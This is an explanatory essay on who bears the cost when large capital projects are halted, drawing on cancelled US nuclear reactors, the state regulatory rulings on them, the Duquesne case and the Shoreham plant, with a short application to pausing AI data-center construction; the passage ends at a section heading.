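# Who pays when large capital projects are halted, and what it implies for pausing AI infrastructure

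## What is a stranded asset, and who can be made to pay for one?

A stranded asset is an asset that loses most of its value before the end of its expected life because of a change in policy, demand or technology. Railways stranded canals, and digital communication stranded the telegraph. An asset can be stranded even before it is finished. By the end of 1982, American utilities had cancelled 100 nuclear reactors, which made up 45 percent of the commercial nuclear capacity they had ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. These figures come from the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a US government study of why the utilities cancelled the reactors and who bore the cost.

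*Introduction to Special Issue* (Caldecott) points out that professions use the term "stranded asset" differently. Accountants look for impairment, which occurs when an asset's book value is more than its owner could recover from it. Energy economists ask whether an investment can still earn a return. Regulators of American power companies speak of "stranded costs", which *Electric Utilities* (Cohen 1998), a Congressional Budget Office paper, defined as the fall in the value of power plants when their owners lose a protected monopoly. Many estimates put that fall at more than $100 billion nationwide. Such a plant may run as well as before, but it can no longer sell its power at a price that repays the investment.

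### What stopping costs

A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guidance on appraising public spending, tells officials to ignore sunk costs when deciding what to do next. It also tells them to count the salvage value of what has already been bought, which is the amount an asset or its parts could earn if sold or put to their next-best use.

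Abandonment cost is a wider measure, the cost that the owner would have avoided had the project never begun. The Energy Information Administration built it from five components:

- cash spent on land, labor, equipment, engineering and permits;
- financing charges that build up during construction, since lenders and shareholders expect a return on their money before the plant earns anything;
- penalties for cancelling contracts;
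- the cost of shutting down the site;
- salvage value, which counts as a negative cost.

An owner knows the cash and the financing charges fairly accurately on the day of cancellation. The rest can take years to settle.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, had completed 44 percent of the first reactor at its Hartsville plant by mid-1982. It had recorded $890 million in expenditures and $70 million in capitalized interest. It estimated that cancelling would add $21 million to pay off contracts and $12 million for minimal site work such as fencing and drainage. The total is $993 million before salvage, and about 97 percent of that was already sunk whether or not TVA cancelled.

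Owners of cancelled reactors were unlikely to recover much from salvage. The market for nuclear equipment was depressed, and the Energy Information Administration expected these owners to compete for a few buyers. A component that would fetch a fair price in an isolated sale may fetch very little when a whole industry halts projects at the same time.

### When to finish and when to stop

No choice can recover a sunk cost, so a project should continue only if V > C, where V is the value of the finished project and C is the remaining cost, both in today's money.

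Suppose a company budgets $2 billion for a power plant it expects to be worth $2.4 billion, and demand for electricity weakens after the company has spent half the budget. If the finished plant would now be worth $1.5 billion, the company should finish it, because the remaining $1 billion of spending buys a plant worth more than that. The company would still lose $500 million on the whole project, but abandoning it would lose the $1 billion already spent. If the finished plant would be worth only $800 million, the company should stop, because finishing would increase its loss from $1 billion to $1.2 billion.

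Salvage value and shutdown costs change the threshold for finishing. If the company could sell the parts for $150 million and would owe $50 million in penalties and site work, stopping would bring in $100 million net, so finishing makes sense only if the plant would be worth more than $1.1 billion. Heavy penalties lower the threshold and can make it rational for the company to finish a plant worth less than the remaining cost. *The Green Book 2026* classes penalties as transfers, which do not in themselves make society richer or poorer. A company and a government can therefore both apply the rule correctly and disagree about whether to finish the plant.

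The rule also treats the remaining cost as known, which it seldom is. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, showed that the effect depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Some costs become clear only through building, and uncertainty about them favors carrying on a little longer, because the builder can still quit if they turn out to be high. Suppose a first phase costs $1 and has an even chance of completing a project worth $2.80. If it fails, a second phase costing $4 will finish the job. Completing the project regardless has an expected cost of $3, which is more than the project is worth. But a builder who will quit if the first phase fails has an expected gain of (0.5 × 2.80) − 1 = $0.40 from starting it.

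Other costs, such as wages or the cost of meeting safety regulators' demands, change whether or not anyone is building, so waiting has value. Suppose a project is worth $3.20 and costs $3 to build today, but next year will cost either $2 or $4 with equal probability. Ignoring interest, building now earns $0.20. Waiting a year and building only if the cost falls earns 0.5 × (3.20 − 2) = $0.60 on average.

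Pindyck applied the full model to American reactors at the end of 1982, when a kilowatt of finished nuclear capacity was worth about $2,000 and cost $1,435 on average to build. Without uncertainty, building was worthwhile if the expected cost was below $1,550, which is less than $2,000 because the value arrives only after years of construction. When he assumed the high end of the plausible range for cost changes outside the builder's control, most of which came from shifting regulation, the limit fell below $900, low enough to justify stopping plants that were 40 percent complete.

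That result assumes that stopping costs nothing and that work can resume later, so it supports a pause more than a permanent cancellation. TVA's experience suggests that pausing does cost money. It cancelled four reactors partly because it would have had to pay every year to keep them ready for a restart, and it did not expect to need their capacity before the late 1990s.

### The possible payers

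Several groups can bear the cost of an abandoned project. Shareholders lose the money they put in. Lenders lose if what remains of the company does not cover its debts. Suppliers lose when they settle for less than the full value of their contracts, as they normally did with cancelled reactors. Some buyers sign take-or-pay contracts, which oblige them to pay for capacity whether or not they take any output. Depending on the terms, they may owe money for output that never arrives. Utility customers pay if a regulator allows the cost into their bills, and they cannot easily buy elsewhere.

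Taxpayers pay through guarantees and compensation, and less visibly through the tax code. A profitable company deducts the loss from its taxable income. According to the Energy Information Administration, this could shift up to half of an abandonment cost from shareholders to taxpayers in the early 1980s. A publicly owned utility has no shareholders, so either its customers pay or it defaults on its bonds.

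Bankruptcy law sets the order in which lenders and shareholders are paid. The U.S. Supreme Court described that order in *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp* (2017), a case about a bankrupt transport company. Lenders with collateral receive the proceeds of that collateral. Certain claims for wages and taxes come next, then general unsecured creditors, who typically include unpaid suppliers. Shareholders get nothing until everyone above them has been paid in full. The court held that a judge may not skip a class of creditors when dismissing a case unless those creditors consent.

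For example, a company owns a single plant worth $50 million, financed with $10 million from shareholders and a $40 million loan secured on the plant. If a halt cuts the plant's value to $45 million, shareholders lose $5 million and the lender loses nothing. If the value falls to $20 million, shareholders lose their entire $10 million and the lender loses $20 million. The table shows how that $30 million loss is divided under different arrangements, ignoring taxes.

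| Arrangement | Shareholders lose | Lender loses | Guarantor pays | Customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $10 million | $20 million | – | – |
| A guarantor covers the lender's first $15 million of losses | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million | – |
| A regulator lets the company charge customers $20 million | $10 million | $0 | – | $20 million |
| A regulator lets the company charge customers $30 million | $0 | $0 | – | $30 million |

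The total loss is the same in every row. A guarantee shifts the lender's loss to the guarantor. If the guarantor is the company's parent, the parent's shareholders lose money they may have thought was safe; if it is a government, taxpayers bear the loss. Captive customers change the order of losses more, since they can pay before shareholders lose anything. In this example, though, their first $20 million goes to the lender, and only what they pay beyond that reaches shareholders. A large utility with many plants, by contrast, would keep paying its lenders out of other income, and without help from customers its shareholders would absorb the whole $30 million.

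### When the decider is not the payer

Managers acting for shareholders usually decide whether to halt a project, unless a government decides for them. Whoever decides may not bear the loss. The Energy Information Administration found that customers and taxpayers had borne most of the cost of cancelled reactors, though they had almost no say in planning or building them.

One result is that utilities overbuild. If a regulator sets prices to cover a utility's costs plus a fixed return on its capital, every additional dollar of plant earns a return, while cost savings go to customers. Cohen notes that this gives utilities a reason to favor capital-intensive projects, which the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described in 1962. Utilities have even more reason to do so when they may be able to pass on the cost of a failed project.

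The same separation can keep a bad project going. Suppose customers must cover the full cost of the half-built $2 billion plant once it runs but owe nothing if the company abandons it. Stopping costs shareholders $1 billion and finishing costs them nothing, so the company finishes, and customers pay $2 billion for a plant worth only $800 million. Debt can have a similar effect without any regulator. Once a plant is worth $20 million and has a $40 million loan against it, its shareholders have nothing left to lose. They gain from any gamble that might raise the plant's value above $40 million, even if the lender bears the cost of failure.

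Generous terms for cancelled projects create the opposite error, which is cancelling projects that are worth finishing. The Energy Information Administration observed that utilities had a stronger incentive to cancel when they could recover more of the cost, and it argued that some of the reactors then at risk were worth finishing. It included Hartsville's two most advanced units because TVA was unlikely to find a cheaper source of round-the-clock power if it could finish them on schedule. Similarly, a government that owes compensation for halting a project has a budgetary reason to let a harmful one continue, but if it owes nothing, it can stop a useful project at other people's expense.

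### Four questions to ask of any halt

1. Who ordered the halt? An owner that gives up on its own project generally has nobody to sue, while an owner stopped by a government may have a claim against it.
2. What had been promised to investors? Cohen judged utilities' case for compensation stronger where governments had directed them to sign expensive power contracts than where they had chosen to build reactors, and concluded that the issue was mostly one of fairness and politics, with economic efficiency a lesser concern.
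3. What else could the asset do? The answer sets the size of the loss before anyone argues over dividing it. Utilities could keep a cancelled reactor's land for another power station and resell its nuclear fuel, but the engineering studies and poured concrete were worth little to anyone else.
4. Could anyone be compelled to pay? Contracted buyers, guarantors and captive customers can all owe money for a project that gives them nothing, and where none of them exists the loss stays with shareholders and lenders.

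For AI data centers, the answers would determine how much value a pause destroys and whose money is lost. The amount destroyed depends on whether the pause forbids new construction, the training of new models or the use of existing ones. The answers would also shape the politics of a pause, since those who expect to bear the loss have a reason to oppose it, and those who can pass the loss on to others have less reason to build cautiously beforehand.

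## How do regulators divide the cost of an abandoned nuclear plant?

In the early 1980s, investor-owned utilities supplied about three-quarters of American electricity. They were private companies with local monopolies, and a public commission in each state set their prices. When one of them cancelled a reactor, the commission also decided how much of the loss customers would pay. Commissions set prices using a formula along these lines:

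Revenue = operating expenses + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed rate of return)

The rate base is the investment on which a regulator lets a utility earn a return. A finished plant normally enters the rate base at cost, and customers repay that cost over decades, with a return on the unpaid balance. Regulators often kept a plant out of the rate base until it was running, and in the meantime the utility added financing charges to the plant's recorded cost. A utility that canceled a plant therefore had a large recorded cost but no plant to put in the rate base, and it had to ask the regulator to let it charge customers anyway.

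The commission first asked whether the utility had spent the money reasonably. It then asked whether the law allowed customers to pay for a plant that would never serve them. If so, it chose how many years they would take to pay and whether they would also owe a return.

### Was the spending prudent?

In a prudence review, a regulator asks whether spending was reasonable given what managers knew at the time. *The Prudent Investment Test in the 1980s* (Burns, Poling and colleagues, 1985), a guide for state commissions, counts 42 state cases that made significant use of the concept between 1974 and 1983, compared with nine in the previous 30 years.

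Commissions presume that a utility's decisions were prudent until someone produces evidence that raises serious doubt. The utility must then prove that it acted reasonably. Commissions may not use hindsight to judge those decisions. Florida's commission once found a utility imprudent for failing to check a hook, which broke and dropped a 2,000-pound test weight onto nuclear fuel assemblies. The state's supreme court reversed the finding because the commission had relied on hindsight. But a utility could not always excuse itself by showing it had done no worse than its peers. Some regulators expected more care than usual from companies building reactors, because mistakes there cost so much.

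For a cancelled reactor, the Energy Information Administration found that commissions asked four questions:

- Was the decision to start the plant sound?
- Were the costs necessary and economical while the project was still viable?
- Was the decision to cancel sound?
- Did managers cancel as soon as they had the information to justify it?

Most of the trouble was over whether a utility should have cancelled its reactor sooner. When utilities ordered most of the reactors they later cancelled, nuclear power looked like the cheapest source of round-the-clock electricity, and by the time they cancelled one, it was usually clear that they were right to do so. Texas regulators decided that Houston Lighting & Power should have cancelled its Allens Creek reactor at least two and a half years earlier. They refused to let the company recover from customers about $166 million of the $362 million it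 sought, which left shareholders to bear that cost. Such a refusal is called a disallowance. The commission also made the company pass the related tax savings on to customers, so the penalty was equivalent to a pre-tax loss of $277 million.

This kind of penalty gives managers a reason to stop a bad project early, since shareholders may have to pay for whatever the company spends after it should have stopped. Utilities that finished their plants also faced scrutiny. Burns and colleagues found that commissions usually investigated cost overruns at length, as New York's did at the Shoreham plant on Long Island, while most inquiries into abandoned plants involved much less staff work. In abandonment cases, it was usually the utilities that invoked prudence, as a defense, and the presumption that they had acted prudently let them recover most or all of their costs.

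### Can customers pay for a plant that never runs?

Under the used-and-useful rule, customers pay a return only on plant that serves them. A cancelled reactor fails this test even if the utility was prudent both in starting it and in cancelling it.

Most commissions divided the cost between customers and investors. They let the utility recover what it had spent on the reactor from customers in annual installments, a process called amortization, but investors earned no return on the balance still owed. Commissions often justified charging customers by arguing that the utility had planned the plant to meet its legal duty to serve them.

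A few states refused any recovery. Wyoming's commission held that a duty to serve customers did not protect investors from the risk of loss. The Ohio Supreme Court overturned an order that had let utilities recover the cost of four reactors, because state law did not recognize the cost of an abandoned project as a cost of providing service. In Oregon, voters passed a measure that barred utilities from earning a return on property that was not currently serving customers, and the state's sole utility commissioner read it as putting the whole cost of failed projects on shareholders. (South Carolina later went the other way, with a law that let utilities charge customers for a reactor's financing costs during construction.)

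Even Oregon's refusal did not protect customers completely. The commissioner let the two utilities keep the profit from buying back their low-interest bonds at a discount. Regulators would normally have passed that profit on to customers. The Energy Information Administration pointed out that future customers would then pay for the more expensive borrowing that replaced those bonds.

### What the commissions decided

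Utilities blamed lower forecasts of electricity demand, at least in part, for about half of the 100 cancellations in the Energy Information Administration's 1983 study. They cited trouble raising money for 44 units, changing safety regulation for 37 and cheaper alternatives for 18. States had refused to certify another six. Of the roughly $10 billion spent, $4.2 billion went to six reactors belonging to publicly owned utilities, which had no shareholders to share the loss.

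The study examined who paid for cancellations that had cost more than $50 million per site and on which at least one commission had ruled. These covered 33 units at 21 sites. For 16 of the 21 cancellations, at least one commission allowed partial recovery of the cost, over two to 20 years and most often ten. New York was the only state that consistently allowed full recovery. The table gives some of the rulings.

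| Regulator | Reactors | What customers paid |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Sterling | All costs over 3 to 10 years, with a return |
| North Carolina | Harris 3 and 4 | All costs over 10 years, with a return on the part financed by debt |
| Oklahoma | Black Fox 1 and 2 | Most costs over 10 years, with a return on the part financed by debt and preferred stock |
| New Jersey | Atlantic 1 and 2 | All costs over 20 years, with no return |
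| California | Sundesert 1 and 2 | Costs other than site costs over 5 years, with no return and no financing charges |
| Oregon | Pebble Springs 1 and 2 | Nothing |

The reasons behind these rulings were sometimes weak. North Carolina's commission allowed a return on the debt-financed part of the Harris loss because lenders had little influence over management, while shareholders elected the board. The Energy Information Administration objected that lenders would get their interest either way unless the company was close to bankruptcy, so the extra money helped shareholders instead. The same commission allowed Virginia Electric Power only partial recovery for its Surry reactors but full recovery for North Anna 4.

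A utility that sold power in several states could get different rulings on the same plant. When Northern States Power cancelled its Tyrone reactor, federal regulators divided the loss among affiliated companies through wholesale prices. Wisconsin regulators allowed the cost to be passed on to customers. Minnesota and North Dakota refused because the plant would never benefit their customers, but courts in both states ruled for the company. Minnesota's commission had appealed when the study was published, so customers there were paying but could still get a refund.

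Potomac Electric Power sold the uranium it had bought for its cancelled Douglas Point reactors at a profit larger than the entire abandonment cost. The District of Columbia's commission let the company cover its loss from the profit and gave customers the rest.

### What ten years without interest costs

Partial recovery sounds generous because customers eventually repay every dollar, but the delay makes those dollars worth less. Suppose a utility loses $1,000 million and a commission lets it collect $100 million at the end of each year for ten years, with no return. If investors could earn 10 percent elsewhere, the payments are worth

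100/1.10 + 100/1.10² + … + 100/1.10¹⁰ ≈ $614 million.

Investors therefore bear the remaining $386 million before tax. If the commission also allowed a 10 percent return on the unpaid balance, customers would pay $200 million in the first year, falling to $110 million in the tenth. Those payments would have a present value of $1,000 million, so investors would lose nothing.

If the utility earns no return on the unrecovered balance, repayment over five years is worth $758 million, while repayment over 20 years is worth only $426 million. A commission can therefore shift hundreds of millions of dollars by changing the repayment period, while still reporting that the utility will recover its whole investment. Securitization can also spread payments over many years, by replacing the utility's unrecovered investment with low-interest bonds that customers repay.

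### How taxpayers end up with a share

Suppose the utility in the example can deduct the $1,000 million from its taxable income in the year it cancels, and pays tax at 48.7 percent, the combined federal, state and local rate that the Energy Information Administration assumed. It saves $487 million in tax that year. It then pays $48.7 million a year in tax on the $100 million a year it collects from customers, so the government recovers the $487 million over ten years, but without interest. At a 10 percent discount rate, those tax payments have a present value of $299 million.

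Taxpayers therefore bear $188 million of the loss, which cuts the shareholders' part from $386 million to $198 million. Customers still pay $614 million. If the commission had allowed no recovery, taxpayers would bear $487 million and shareholders $513 million. Under the 21 percent federal corporate tax rate that took effect in 2018, and ignoring state taxes, ten-year recovery would leave taxpayers bearing only $81 million and shareholders $305 million.

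The Energy Information Administration made a more detailed calculation for a hypothetical reactor cancelled in July 1983. The plant had a recorded cost of $720 million, including $220 million of financing charges. Cancelling its contracts cost another $100 million, and salvage brought in $50 million. The utility could not deduct the financing charges when it wrote off the plant, so it saved taxes equal to 48.7 percent of the remaining $550 million, or $268 million, in the year of cancellation. The study valued all payments and tax effects, from the start of construction to the end of repayment, as of the cancellation date, and they totaled about $859 million. The table shows who bore this cost if customers repaid the loss but paid the utility no return on it.

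| Years of repayment | Shareholders and other investors | Customers | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| 10 | 28% | 30% | 43% |
| 15 | 34% | 16% | 50% |
| 20 | 38% | 6% | 56% |
| 30 | 43% | −6% | 63% |

Rows may not add up to 100 percent because of rounding.

Taxpayers bear much more here than in the simple example because the study also counted tax benefits that the utility received while building, such as investment tax credits and deductions for interest. Customers shared in those benefits through slightly lower prices during construction. Over a 30-year repayment period, these early savings were worth more to customers as a group than the later charges cost them.

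These percentages depend on how much customers value having money sooner. The table discounts customers' payments at the same rates it uses for the utility. If customers discounted future payments at 5.5 percent, roughly what a savings account paid, their share under ten-year repayment would be 39 percent. At 20 percent, about what credit cards charged, it would be 23 percent. The calculation also assumes that the utility had enough taxable profit to use its deductions, but a company in serious trouble might not have enough.

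Investors bore less than half of the loss in every case. The study warned that the tax write-off gave utilities a reason to cancel plants so far along that they would otherwise have kept building them. This incentive was strong in the early 1980s because tax rates were high, and it is weaker today.

A commission might also later take back the cost recovery it had granted. The study treated this as a small risk, but a new law in Pennsylvania was already putting such a recovery in doubt.

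### Can a state change the rules after the money is spent?

Duquesne Light and Pennsylvania Power joined three other utilities in 1967 to build seven nuclear reactors, and in 1980 they cancelled four of them. Duquesne had spent about $35 million on its share and Pennsylvania Power nearly $10 million. The state commission's investigation found that the companies had acted prudently at every stage, from the decision to build to the decision to cancel. In January 1983 the commission let Duquesne raise its prices. The increase included $3.5 million a year for ten years to recover the loss, without a return on that money.

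About a month earlier, however, Pennsylvania had enacted a law that kept the cost of a power plant out of the rate base, and out of customers' bills, until the plant was "used and useful". The commission thought it could still allow amortization, but the state's supreme court disagreed. The utilities argued that the law had taken their property without the compensation the U.S. Constitution requires.

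In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the utility, holding that a state does not take a utility's property simply by refusing to let it recover the cost of an investment that never serves the public, even a prudent one. The Court focused on the utility's total revenue. The Constitution forbids prices so low that they confiscate the company's property, but it does not require each part of the price calculation to be fair on its own. The Court was following *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), which held that courts should judge a price order by its end result.

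By that standard Duquesne had lost little. The $35 million it could not recover was 1.9 percent of its rate base, and removing the yearly installment cut its allowed revenue by 0.4 percent. It could still earn a 16.14 percent return on equity. The court noted that the commission could constitutionally have reached the same revenue by allowing the recovery and lowering the return on equity. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that "The Constitution is not designed to arbitrate these economic niceties."

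The justices also declined to make prudence the constitutional test for what utilities may recover. States may choose among several ways of setting prices, which divide good and bad luck differently:

| Method | A prudent plant that the utility cancels | A plant now worth more than it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prudent investment | Customers repay the cost with a return | Return on original cost |
| Modified prudent investment | Customers repay the cost without a return | Return on original cost |
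| Used and useful | Customers pay nothing | Return on original cost |
| Fair value | Customers pay nothing | Return on the higher current value |

The court did warn that a state would raise "serious constitutional questions" if it arbitrarily switched between methods so that investors bore the losses on bad plants but never received the gains on good ones. *Economic Due Process For Public Utilities* (1991), an Energy Bar Association article, also found in the opinion some notion of a legal right to earn a return on at least part of the capital invested. Neither point helped Duquesne. In 1985, Pennsylvania changed its law again to permit amortization of prudent spending on cancelled plants, but the change came too late to affect the case.

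The companies had a strong fairness argument. Their lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that they had decided to build the reactors under extreme pressure from the state commission, and that state law required them to prepare for future demand. By that account, the commission pushed the companies to invest and later agreed that customers should repay them, and the legislature then cancelled the repayment.

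Kolbe and Tye (1991), in *The Duquesne Opinion*, argued that the court had underestimated the damage because both of its measures of a "slight" loss captured only a fraction of the real one. The 0.4 percent, for instance, compares one lost installment with one year's revenue, but Duquesne lost ten installments. Kolbe and Tye warned that courts using such measures could dismiss even quite large losses as too small to matter.

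Their larger objection was that the new rule exposed investors to big losses without a matching chance of gain. They compared a utility's shareholders to buyers of a risky bond. A bond that promises 13.5 percent will pay less on average, because the borrower sometimes defaults and never pays more than it promised. Suppose investors want an average return of 10 percent and see a one-in-20 chance of losing everything to a disallowance. The regulator must then allow a return of about 15.8 percent, because 0.95 × 1.158 ≈ 1.10. If it allows only 10 percent, investors can expect to earn 4.5 percent on average.

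The Supreme Court had presumed that Pennsylvania's commission adjusted returns for such risks. Kolbe and Tye replied that the usual methods of setting returns could fall well short of compensating investors for them. Even if a commission adjusted returns properly, customers would still pay for cancelled plants, through a premium every year instead of a bill after a cancellation. Pennsylvania passed its law after the utilities had invested, so Duquesne's shareholders had no chance to demand a premium for the risk the law created.

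### Did disallowances frighten utilities away from investing?

Richard Pierce, a law professor, argued in *The Regulatory Treatment of Mistakes in Retrospect* (1984) that making shareholders pay for cancelled plants and excess capacity would discourage utilities from building expensive plants that customers needed. Burns and colleagues warned that strict prudence reviews could lead utilities to invest as little as possible, or even bankrupt some and raise the cost of capital. Kolbe and Tye expected the disincentive to invest to last indefinitely unless regulators changed their methods.

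Thomas Lyon and John Mayo tested this fear in *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior* (2005). State regulators had disallowed more than $19 billion of spending on 37 generating units, mostly nuclear. The regulators might have been punishing bad management, or they might have been behaving opportunistically, by encouraging companies to invest and then refusing to pay once the money was sunk.

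A utility that suffered a disallowance could be expected to cut investment whether the commission had broken its word or punished bad management, so such a cut cannot show which explanation is right. Lyon and Mayo therefore looked at other utilities regulated by the same state commission. Those utilities should have become more reluctant to invest if they had seen the commission break its word, but a well-run utility had little reason to change its plans if it had seen the commission punish a badly run one.

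When regulators disallowed one utility's costs, other utilities in the state generally did not cut investment, which counts against opportunism as the main explanation. The exception was utilities with nuclear plants under construction, which did invest less.

This is better evidence than the critics had, since Pierce, and Kolbe and Tye, were mostly reasoning about what investors ought to do. But it does not fully answer them, because a utility with a legal duty to meet demand cannot simply stop building, so its investment might hold up even if its shareholders had become more nervous. The exception also fits the critics' account fairly well, because companies with half-built reactors had the most money exposed to the next ruling. But those companies may equally have seen their own management problems in the neighboring utility's case and expected the same penalty.

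## Who paid for the Shoreham nuclear plant?

Most utilities that abandoned a reactor did so before finishing it. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), an investor-owned utility east of New York City, finished its Shoreham plant and then gave it away. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* (May 1988) reported that Shoreham was the first completed American nuclear plant to be abandoned before it opened. In the *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996), the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, worked out who was paying for the plant.

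### From $75 million to $5.6 billion

LILCO announced the plant in 1965 and revised its plans several times before construction began in 1973.

| Year of estimate | Planned size | Estimated cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | – | $65–75 million | – |
| 1967 | 540 megawatts | $124 million | 1973 |
| 1969 | 820 megawatts | $217 million | 1975 |
| 1973 | 820 megawatts | $560 million | 1977 |

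The final cost was $5.6 billion, at least 75 times the first estimate, while consumer prices roughly tripled over the same period. About $2 billion of the total (36 percent) went to carrying costs, mostly interest on LILCO's borrowing.

LILCO blamed most of the overrun on changing federal safety rules. *Showdown at Shoreham* (Davis, 2018), a sympathetic account published by the American Nuclear Society, summarizes the company's 1982 explanation. New rules forced workers to tear out installed equipment, which often disturbed other equipment nearby. Contractors would not agree to fixed prices while the design was still changing, so LILCO had to pay whatever the work cost, and each delay added more interest.

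The state's Public Service Commission, which set LILCO's prices, put part of the blame on management. In December 1985, after a prudence review, it barred LILCO from charging customers for $1.4 billion of the cost.

### Why LILCO kept going

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission would not license a reactor without an emergency evacuation plan, and its rules required state and local governments to take part. Suffolk County, where the plant stood, withdrew from LILCO's plan in 1983. State and local officials argued that Long Island's geography made a safe evacuation impossible.

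By then LILCO had finished major construction. Carrying costs were about $30 million a month, according to the New York Court of Appeals in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. Cuomo* (1991). In August 1985 the company began testing the reactor at up to 5 percent of its capacity, even though this would make the plant and its fuel radioactive. Managers told the Comptroller that they had expected a full license and thought further delay would only add to the cost.

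The test made abandonment more expensive. Dismantling the plant cost $181.5 million and disposing of the contaminated fuel cost $115 million, whereas a utility that had never used its fuel could resell it. Suppose the test caused all of that $297 million in costs, and that testing early would bring a licensed plant into service a year sooner, saving $360 million in carrying costs. The test was then worth the risk if the chance of a license was better than about 45 percent, so it was not obviously reckless. Customers ultimately paid for the cleanup.

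Managers were also right that the plant could get a license. Federal officials tested LILCO's evacuation plan in 1986 without the county's participation and approved it. In October 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped the rule requiring local participation, and in April 1989 it granted a full operating license.

LILCO had misjudged the state government. Customers were already angry about its slow repairs after Hurricane Gloria in September 1985, and the Chernobyl accident the following April increased their fear of the plant. In July 1986 the legislature created the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), a public body that could buy LILCO, by compulsory purchase if necessary. The law required LIPA to close Shoreham once it acquired the plant.

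### The settlement

LIPA made three offers for LILCO's shares in the spring of 1988, at $8.75, $10 and $12 a share, and the company's board rejected them all. Time reported that Governor Mario Cuomo then gave LILCO until midnight on May 25 to sell the plant or face a takeover battle, for which the state had prepared a $7.8 billion bid. The two sides announced a deal about 90 minutes after the deadline. The legislature refused to ratify it, so the two sides signed a very similar agreement in February 1989 that did not expressly require the legislature's approval.

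LILCO agreed to transfer Shoreham to LIPA for $1, never to run it as a nuclear plant, and to reimburse LIPA for the cost of closing it. In return, the state agreed to help make LILCO's debt investment grade again, meaning safe enough for cautious lenders. Most of that help came from customers, through higher prices. The Public Service Commission allowed increases of 5.4 percent in February 1989 and 5 percent in both December 1989 and December 1990, and it expected increases of 4.5 to 5 percent a year for most of the following decade. The later increases were slightly smaller and stopped in 1994. Together, the increases through December 1993 raised prices by about 31 percent.

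The settlement also provided for LILCO to resume paying dividends, at $1 per common share in 1989, rising to $2 in 1991. Judge Hancock described these terms in his dissent in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. Cuomo*. He argued that the legislature had created LIPA to replace LILCO, and that the governor had instead used LIPA to rescue LILCO. The majority upheld the settlement, ruling that the law let LIPA acquire the plant without taking over the utility.

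### The ledger

Halting the plant caused only part of the loss. At Pindyck's figure of about $2,000 per kilowatt of finished nuclear capacity in 1982, a plant of Shoreham's size would be worth roughly $1.6 billion, so about $4 billion would have been lost even if Shoreham had opened. The plant may have been worth even less to Long Island, since the State Energy Office did not expect the island to need more generating capacity until 2005.

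The table shows how the Comptroller's figures divide the cost, before interest and tax.

| Cost | Amount | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction spending that the commission disallowed | $1.4 billion | Shareholders |
| The rest of the construction cost | $4.2 billion | Customers |
| Closing, dismantling and owning the plant | $965 million | Customers |

Customers therefore bore about 79 percent of the $6.6 billion total. The $4.2 billion became a "regulatory asset", an entry on LILCO's books for money the regulator had agreed to let it collect from customers later. LILCO was to collect it over 40 years, and $3.5 billion remained at the end of 1994. The $965 million included $418 million in property taxes and similar payments on a plant that never sold any power.

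Shareholders lost less than $1.4 billion after tax because LILCO could deduct more than $780 million of the disallowed spending. At the 34 percent federal tax rate of the time, the deduction would have saved it about $265 million. That would cut the shareholders' share of the total from 21 percent to 17 percent and leave federal taxpayers with 4 percent. LILCO said it would have received a similar deduction for depreciation if the plant had run. Hancock put the deduction for the whole plant at $2 billion, worth up to $680 million in tax, so the taxpayers' share may have been much larger.

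LILCO also pointed out that its shareholders had gone five years without dividends, which it valued at about $1 billion. Adding this to the $1.4 billion would probably count some of the same loss twice, because unpaid dividends stay in the company, where they can cover losses or repay debt, and shareholders still own whatever is left. The Comptroller recorded no loss for LILCO's lenders.

Shoreham accounted for 32 percent of the average LILCO customer's bill in 1994, or $424 a year for a household and $3,735 for a business. LILCO's average price that summer was 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, the highest in the country and almost double the national average of 9.3 cents. Taking 32 percent off would have left about 12.2 cents, still above the national average, so Shoreham explains roughly two-thirds of the gap.

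### The takeover, and the debt that was due to end in 2026

LIPA took over LILCO on May 28, 1998. It issued bonds and used the proceeds to buy all of the company's common stock, as LIPA's *Annual Disclosure Report* (2026) describes. LIPA kept the power lines and an 18 percent share of a working reactor upstate. The gas business and the fossil-fuel plants went to a private company, KeySpan.

Newsday, citing a State Assembly analysis, reported that LIPA was to issue about $7.6 billion in bonds and take on $476 million of LILCO's existing debt. About $2.4 billion went to shareholders, and another $3.2 billion was to refinance older LILCO debt, most of it tied to Shoreham. The takeover left the cost of the plant in place but made it cheaper to finance, because LIPA could sell tax-exempt bonds at lower interest rates and had no income tax or dividends to pay. Part of the saving came from federal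 taxpayers, who lost the tax that LILCO and its investors would have paid.

Newsday also reported that LIPA would finish paying off the takeover debt in 2026. This claim is based on the "acquisition adjustment", the amount LIPA paid for LILCO beyond the value of the net assets it received. LIPA has been writing it off at about $111 million a year, and LIPA's *Basic Financial Statements and Required Supplementary Information* (2026) schedules the last of it for October 2026. LIPA's *Quarterly Unaudited Financial Report* (2026) lists a balance of $42.7 million on June 30, so the write-off was close to schedule, but the June accounts are too early to show whether it finished.

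Writing off an asset does not repay the debt behind it, however. LIPA still had about $9.2 billion of long-term debt in June 2026, more than it took on in 1998. Since 1998 it has borrowed heavily to improve the grid and refinanced many of its older bonds, some through securitization. The refinancing makes it hard to tell which of today's bonds still finance Shoreham.

One Shoreham charge will certainly continue after 2026. Local governments in Suffolk had overvalued the plant and collected too much property tax on it. Under a settlement in 2000, LIPA borrowed to give customers $458 million in rebates and credits over five years. Since June 2003 it has recovered that money, with interest, through a surcharge on customers in Suffolk alone, whose local governments had received the excess tax. The surcharge was to last about 25 years, until around 2028, and LIPA still had $197 million to recover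 at the end of 2025.

### Was it a bailout?

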